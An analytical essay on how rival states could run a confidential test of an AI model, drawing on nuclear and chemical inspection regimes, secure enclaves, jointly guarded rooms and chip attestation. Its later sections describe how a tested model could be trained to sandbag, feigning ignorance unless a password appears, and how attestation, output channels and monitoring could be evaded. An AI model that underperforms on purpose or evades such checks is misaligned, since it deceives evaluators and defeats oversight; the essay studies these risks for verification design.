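Iran does not appear to have used its right to arbitration in this dispute, and has withdrawn access instead. In 2023 it barred about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors assigned to Iran. Before that, it had tried something closer to what Williamson calls a hostage. From February 2021 the agency's cameras kept recording, but Iran held the recordings and promised to hand them over if the United States lifted its sanctions. The United States did not lift the sanctions, Iran removed the cameras in June 2022, and the agency does not seem to have received the recordings.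 The recordings were a poor hostage because the agency suffered most from losing them, while the United States decided whether to lift the sanctions.

### Which parts of a court did they replace?

| | Iran–US Security Account | EU–US bank data agreement | Chemical weapons rules | Nuclear inspection rules in Iran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | American claims against Iran | Europeans' payment records | Industrial and military secrets | Industrial and nuclear secrets |
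| Who watched | A Dutch bank and nine arbitrators | Europol, resident overseers, auditors and visiting reviewers | The host state and the OPCW's own management | The host state and the IAEA's own management |
| Cost of a breach | Loss of the money on deposit, but no penalty for failing to refill it | Blocked searches, and possibly suspension | Discipline for staff, and loss of immunity in serious cases | Discipline for staff, and loss of access for the agency |
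| Record | Over $2.5 billion in private awards; below the minimum from November 1992 | 114 searches blocked in three years; one late deletion | No known case before the commission; two former inspectors found in breach | Accusations unresolved; cooperation suspended in 2025 |
| Legal function replaced | Judgment and collection | Search warrant and injunction | Protective order, which limits who sees evidence | Protective order, and the right to exclude a person |
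| Function left empty | Enforcing the duty to refill | Damages, and proof of collection elsewhere | Damages, and in practice independent judgment | Damages, and in practice independent judgment |

Only the Security Account set money aside, and it covered financial claims. An arbitrator can work out what Iran owed for a seized factory, and a bank can transfer the sum. None of the three arrangements that protect information sets aside money to pay for leaks. This may be partly because nobody could agree beforehand on what a secret was worth, but governments were also unwilling to accept liability. The American statute on chemical inspections shows that a state can at least insure its own companies against leaks.

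The bank data agreement gives information the best protection of the three because its overseers can act before a result leaves the system. They don't have to prove wrongdoing, and a mistaken block only delays a search. But the agreement is between allies who both want the data used. Keohane's diffuse reciprocity probably also helps sustain the agreement, since the EU accepted American assurances in 2013 that it would hardly have accepted from Russia. The agreement is therefore weak evidence for what two rivals would tolerate.

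The chemical and nuclear rules do operate between rivals, and under them the inspected state protects itself mainly by limiting access. It can do this on suspicion alone, which helps when proof is almost impossible to get. But a state with something to hide can do the same, and the other side cannot easily tell the difference. When Iran barred experienced inspectors in 2023, it may have been guarding against spies, punishing Western governments or concealing its work, and the agency had no independent body that could find out which.

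## What would two rival states need for a confidential test of an AI model?

A rival that tests an AI model could steal the whole secret at once, whereas nuclear and chemical inspectors learn a state's secrets piece by piece. Suppose state A declares that its AI model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. State B doubts this and has written 500 questions to find out. A will not hand over the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who has them can run the model. B will not hand over its questions, because A could train the model to fail them and learn from them how much B knows about such weapons. Both might accept a test inside an enclave that released only the result, if they could trust the result and be sure that nothing else got out.

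Two states that distrust each other's chips can still guard a room together and control everything that leaves it, so keeping the model's weights from leaking is probably the easier part. It is much harder to show that state A brought the model it really uses, and that the model answered as well as it could.

### What each side could steal or fake

A might:

- copy the questions and train its next model on them;
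- bring a weaker model than the one it uses;
- train the model to answer badly whenever a question looks like part of a test, which researchers call sandbagging;
- forge the attestation, especially if the chip maker is on its territory.

B might:

- copy the weights;
- hide information about the model in the result;
- ask about subjects outside the agreement, such as A's military research;
- announce a false result, or accuse A of cheating to get out of the agreement.

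The model's weights take up far more space than the test questions. At about 100 words each, the 500 questions take up roughly 300 kilobytes. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, more than three million times as much. If only one-page reports of 3 kilobytes each can leave the enclave, B would need over 300 million of them to smuggle out the weights, but A could smuggle out the questions in 100. A strict limit on output therefore protects the weights very well and the questions much less. It also does little to protect small secrets about the model, such as a clever design trick that an engineer could memorize.

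The model's answers need protection too. If A's model can explain how to make the weapon, a full transcript would give B the instructions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests releasing very little, such as only "pass" or "fail", and having the approved program let the tester run the model without reading individual weights. A score out of 500 can carry about nine bits of hidden information, while "pass" or "fail" can carry only one. But then a program inside the enclave has to grade the answers, and neither side can check the grading against them afterwards. B could reassure A by showing it more of the test, but that would make it easier to cheat on the test.

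### Trials between friends

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the first trial of this kind with real secrets on both sides, which Google announced in August 2026. One tester, AVERI, a non-profit institute that evaluates AI, used questions that no model had ever processed, from a benchmark run by the consortium MLCommons. The other, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, used its own questions about harmful content in Singapore. The Singapore test seems to be the closest anyone has come to the case of A and B, because a government body tested a foreign company's secret model, though Singapore and Google were partners rather than rivals.

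A rival would not accept some features of the trial. Running the model on open-source components alone would have taken Google a great deal of extra engineering, so the testers could not inspect all the code. Trask and colleagues report that AVERI knew this and accepted it. B could not accept it, because hidden code might detect the test or save the questions. Google also supplied the cloud and the service that checked the attestation. Outsiders could read the source code of the enclave's operating system, but they could not reproduce its fingerprint by rebuilding it, because each build uses private signing keys.

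The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was small, came from an earlier generation and ran on a single graphics processor. Google therefore risked far less than it would have with its best model. Larger models need many processors, and the traffic between them exposes more information to an observer.

An earlier pilot, in 2024, used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset as stand-ins. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that staff from Anthropic, the UK's AI Safety Institute and OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software, took 28 minutes to agree on the computation and run it. Moving the files and computing took only 71 seconds of that. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the pilot did not protect anyone's real secrets. After the 2026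 trial, Trask and colleagues still named legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, and rival states would take much longer over both.

The US government is interested in the method. In March 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed a research agreement with OpenMined. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) lists national security among the reasons models or test questions may need to stay confidential. The agreement covers research and does not mention tests with a rival.

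### Would the hardware withstand a hostile state?

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that secure testing is nearly solved in theory, at least for basic tests. They doubt that existing chips are secure enough for use between rival states, because NVIDIA did not design its chips' security features to withstand advanced physical attacks and nobody has tested them rigorously enough in the real world. If the flaws cannot be repaired, they expect a solution to take several years.

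Their doubts look justified, because researchers have since forged attestation with equipment costing under $1,000. One of their objections has weakened, because newer servers can protect eight graphics processors together, whereas NVIDIA's protection in 2024 covered only one at a time. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for defending AI systems against the most capable attackers, still finds that current products have no defence against an attacker who combines several permitted operations to get data out.

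Baker and colleagues are similarly pessimistic about the security features in AI chips. Chip makers compete on speed and early delivery, and better security can make chips slower and delay their release. Flaws in the silicon usually cannot be fixed after manufacture. Replacing four million graphics processors at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

The outlook is worse for a whole treaty. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale from currently deployable to speculative. Cloud billing records and rough measurements of power use are available now. On-chip meters that count calculations still need research, as do other mechanisms that a treaty would need most. Ansari cites an estimate that such chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use.

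Ansari also argues that treaty hardware should make tampering evident but need not prevent it, as with the seals that nuclear inspectors use. This is sensible for a limit on training, because other states would have time to respond to a broken seal before the forbidden model is finished. It is a poor standard for protecting weights, because by the time A discovers a broken seal, B may already have the model.

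### Why nobody can give the weights back

If B copies A's model, A still has its own copy, so there is nothing to return. A deletion certificate would prove no more than it does between companies, because B could hide a terabyte of data on a pocket-sized disk. With the copy, B could run the model in secret, remove its safeguards, or search it for weaknesses to exploit in the systems where A uses it.

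Part of the damage fades with time. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If A had the same lead over B, a copy of A's newest model would save B at most about seven months, and a copy of last year's model might save it nothing. Knowledge of a model's weaknesses would remain useful to B for as long as A relied on that model.

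A company in A's position could hope for damages, or for a royalty on each product that used its secret. Let *V* be what a believable result is worth to A, *L* the loss if B copies the weights, *r* the share of that loss that A can expect to recover, and ε the probability that the test leads to a copy. Leaving other costs aside, the test is worthwhile for A only if

ε < *V* / ((1 − *r*)*L*).

Suppose *V* is $200 million and *L* is $10 billion. If A could expect to recover half the loss in court, it could accept a 4 per cent chance of theft. Without a court, *r* is zero and A can accept only 2 per cent. These figures are invented, but in general, the less A can recover through the law, the more reliably technical safeguards must prevent theft.

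The risk also accumulates. At 2 per cent per test, twelve monthly tests would carry a 22 per cent chance of at least one theft. But ε should include only the risk that the test adds. B's hackers are presumably already trying to steal the weights from A's own data centres, and a heavily guarded room that operates for a day might add little risk.

### Guarding the machine together

Joint custody relies least on anyone's chips. Baker and colleagues propose "trusted clusters", small groups of computers that both sides secure, each against the other. Applied to this case, the arrangement could work as follows:

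1. B supplies the computers and guards them in an inner room, so A cannot rig them to give a false result.
2. A controls the outer room around it, including the doors and cables. Metal walls block radio signals.
3. A brings in the encrypted weights and B the encrypted questions. Both check the software before they release the keys.
4. B's operators run the test. A's staff supervise them and make sure that the screens show nothing except what the agreement allows.
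5. The result leaves on a single cable that both sides can read, and A's guards search everyone who goes out.

This greatly reduces the risk of the physical attacks that chip makers exclude from their guarantees, because nobody can spend time alone with the machine. Even if B's computers could read the weights, B would still have to get them past A's guards. Baker and colleagues accept that someone might bribe a guard, but note that A runs the same risk in its own data centres. The test questions are harder to protect than the weights, because A's supervisors must be close enough to spot a hidden disk but must not see the text of the test. The screens should therefore show only whether the program is running.

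The cable could use a method from Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026). *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a device that would record fingerprints of all data entering or leaving a data centre. A passive optical splitter, which has no processor, sends part of the light in a fibre to each side, so A can check every bit that goes to B. The device also re-times the signals, because a sender could otherwise hide a message in the gaps between them. The two sides jointly generate any random numbers they need, so that neither can choose them. The device still has to be built, and the design assumes that somebody else guards the building.

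Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, goes further and treats every chip made abroad as untrusted, even after inspection. He expects a cheating state to want to stay hidden, which helps the defenders because they need to catch it only once. But he acknowledges that the cheater can practise on a replica until the attack works reliably. He also recommends that each team of inspectors include people from different backgrounds who watch one another.

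### Sites, chips and money

If the test room is in state A, A's government could send in troops and seize B's questions, while a room in B would put A's model weights at risk. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a data centre that both sides have verified, and a neutral country is one option for its location. A neutral site makes seizure less likely, but the host could also spy on the test, and Switzerland's neutrality did not protect customers of the Swiss cipher-machine maker Crypto AG from US and West German spying. The two rivals should therefore use the host's land and police, but keep their own guards inside.

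Even if the two states inspect the chips together, they may miss tampering. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues cite a survey that found no single inspection technique is enough against a highly capable adversary. An attacker could change the electrical properties of a few transistors without changing the visible layout, or swap one piece of silicon for another inside the package.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest taking apart a random sample of finished devices, for example one in a thousand. If a factory has compromised 1,000 devices, the chance of catching at least one is 63 per cent, but if it has compromised only one, the chance is 0.1 per cent. Sampling is therefore useful against a state that wants to train a forbidden model on thousands of altered chips, but almost useless against theft of the weights, since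 Aarne and Petrie note that one compromised device may be enough for that. A and B could improve the odds by drawing the chips for the test at random from a large stock, so nobody would know in advance which ones to alter.

Another of Aarne and Petrie's ideas fits the test better. Each side supplies a security chip built to the same specification, all data pass through both chips, and the device locks if their outputs differ. A hidden function in one chip then cannot add anything to the result unless the other chip adds the same thing. The two sides still need to trust the part that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie would put that part inside several nested enclosures from different makers.

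Destroying the equipment afterwards costs little compared with the model, since eight graphics processors at $30,000 each cost $240,000. Destroying it prevents B from later recovering traces of the weights from the machine, but doesn't affect a copy that has already left. It also destroys any evidence of tampering with a chip. The sides could cut the power, wipe the memory and let both teams examine the hardware in the same room before shredding it.

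A deposit at a neutral bank can enforce promises whose breach is easy to see, such as releasing the result or paying for the building. Like the blockchain deposits, it is less effective against secret copying, which is hard to prove. If the model is worth $10 billion to B and A has a 10 per cent chance of proving the theft, B would have to deposit more than $100 billion for the expected penalty to exceed the gain.

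The simplest protection is for each side to bring only material whose leak would do it little harm. A could bring a model that it plans to replace within weeks, and B could write questions that it will use only once and that reveal nothing about its own weapons research. If the room works, they could bring more valuable material next time. The drawback is that a result for an old model is weak evidence about the new one, which is usually the one B worries about.

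### The right model, answering honestly

Attestation cannot show that A uses the tested file anywhere else. Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing the fingerprint of the weights tested with that of the weights in use. A's working data centres would then also have to run the model in enclaves or admit inspectors. To connect the file to a declared training run, B would need to repeat parts of the training and compare the results. Scher and Thiergart estimate that technology for proving such a match is one to four years from being ready.

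If A sells access to the model, B can ask the public version similar questions and check whether it performs about as well. B cannot do this with a model that A uses only for intelligence work. B's spies might notice a much stronger model's effects on A's economy or armed forces, but Scher and Thiergart warn that two important uses, cyber operations and AI research, may be hard to detect.

Sandbagging is worse because it can defeat a test even when the test runs correctly on the right model. A could train the model to act ignorant about pathogens unless the question contains a password. The weights, fingerprint and attestation would all be genuine. B could try to bring out the hidden ability by training the model further inside the enclave, but that requires deeper access and a much longer list of approved programs. Scher and Thiergart think ruling out sandbagging may be impossible for sufficiently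 advanced AI.

B should therefore trust a success more than a failure. If the model answers the weapons questions well, and A has not seen them beforehand, B has strong evidence of the model's ability. If the model fails, B learns only that it either lacks the ability or is concealing it. But A needs a failure to support its declaration. The test would work better for a claim that the model *can* do something, such as finding flaws in software that both states want to repair.

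### Doing a court's work without a court

| What contracts and courts do | Replacement for A and B | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Agree the rules | A treaty naming the room, the guards, the output and the fingerprint of the approved software | Whether the file is the model that A really uses |
| Detect a breach | Searches, shared recordings of the cable, informants and spies | A copy that left unnoticed, or a hidden second model |
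| Prove it | Sealed fingerprints and logs, with a copy for each side | Records inside a secret service |
| Judge it | Agreed steps of investigation, then a panel with a neutral chair | A state that rejects the finding |
| Impose a cost | No further tests, loss of other benefits, and a deposit for visible defaults | A theft worth more than all future cooperation |
| Repair the harm | New questions for B; new safeguards and a faster replacement for A's model | The copied weights |

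Detection would be weaker in practice than the row on it suggests. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the AI chips, taps on the network, sensors for quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If each layer had an even chance of catching a breach and all were fully independent, together they would miss fewer than 2 per cent of breaches. But Baker and colleagues designed the layers to detect the use of thousands of chips over several months. B could run a copied model on far fewer chips, so A would depend mainly on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence, and B's secret services would be trying to defeat all three at once.

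A whistleblower who reports that B's intelligence service has copied A's model would be committing treason under B's law. A treaty could give inspectors regular private meetings with the staff of the test room, but it could hardly give them the same access to intelligence officers.

Cheating is hard to prove even when both sides see the same fault. As Cankaya notes in his system overview, a mismatched fingerprint could mean that someone cheated, a cosmic ray flipped a bit or the checking software made an error. B has little to fear if it can blame every anomaly on a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if A treats every anomaly as cheating. He recommends that both sides test the equipment beforehand to learn which false alarms it produces, and agree on a procedure that ends with a finding of either error or malice.

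Baker and colleagues propose that in ambiguous cases the suspicious side ask for an explanation, then investigate a specific point, then demand more intrusive checks in that area. It may later call for a pause or impose a partial penalty. This sequence is reasonable for repeated inspections of data centres but too slow to protect the weights in a single test, so the agreement should also let A cut the power at once without giving a reason. In the Google trial, whoever launched the enclave could switch it off but had no other special privilege. A might abuse such a switch if the test was going badly, so B should be free to treat an unexplained stop as a failed test.

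Aarne and Petrie propose a guarantee processor beside each AI chip that produces checkable statements about what the chip has done, but they leave it to the states to punish violations by retaliating. In an agreement based on verification, everyone would understand that if one state stops complying, the others will retaliate and probably stop complying too. This threat is real if both states want the restrictions to continue. Like the threat to suspend a treaty, it is much weaker once B has the model. A reciprocal test in the same week, with both models in the room, would give each side something to lose, but it would help less if one model were much better than the other.

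### Is such an agreement worth having?

The argument for a test is that, without one, A and B must each guess the other's abilities from spying and boasts, and each is likely to prepare for the worst. Even an imperfect result can correct a bad guess. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* points out that states accepted nuclear inspectors, despite the expense and intrusion, because they believed the danger was grave. States willing to negotiate about AI at all would probably share that belief.

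Aarne and Petrie add a simple model of whether states would stick to a wider agreement that limits dangerous AI. They assume each side values winning the AI race about one and a half times as highly as the present balance of power, and that whoever breaks the agreement first has a 75 per cent chance of winning. A perceived risk of catastrophe of about 10 per cent could then be enough to keep both in the agreement. A rough calculation supports this. If losing and catastrophe are both worth 0 and the present balance is worth 1, breaking the agreement is worth (1 − *c*) × 0.75 × 1.5, where *c* is the risk of catastrophe. This falls below 1 when *c* exceeds 11 per cent. But the result depends heavily on how much the leaders want to win. If winning is worth twice as much as the present balance, *c* has to exceed 33 per cent.

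The opposing argument is that the test could make both sides less safe. A would put its weights within reach of a hostile intelligence service, and B might relax because of a result A had faked. A state planning to cheat would especially value an official certificate. Leaders could also find a small risk of theft harder to defend politically than having no agreement, since they would be blamed for a theft they had made possible.

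Monitoring equipment that takes years to develop would also have to be ready before any pause in AI development begins. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models such a pause for the most advanced AI. In the model, cooperation can last as long as the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. As computers improve during the pause, a cheater needs less time to reach the level at which development was paused, so the other side has less time to respond. In one worked example, cooperation is possible for about 19 months from the start of the pause. Harack and colleagues judge that compliance with rules for computations in data centres cannot be verified today, but could be after five years of serious effort.

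A single test is a more realistic starting point than a treaty on all advanced AI because it does not need equipment in every data centre. A and B could set up a jointly guarded room with an expendable model and disposable questions long before either trusted the other's chips. They would learn how often the equipment raises false alarms and whether the guards can work together. At present, A should not bring its best model, and B should not treat a model's failure on a weapons test as proof that it is harmless. These limits remove much of the test's value for arms control, but they keep the harm from a theft within what A can bear.
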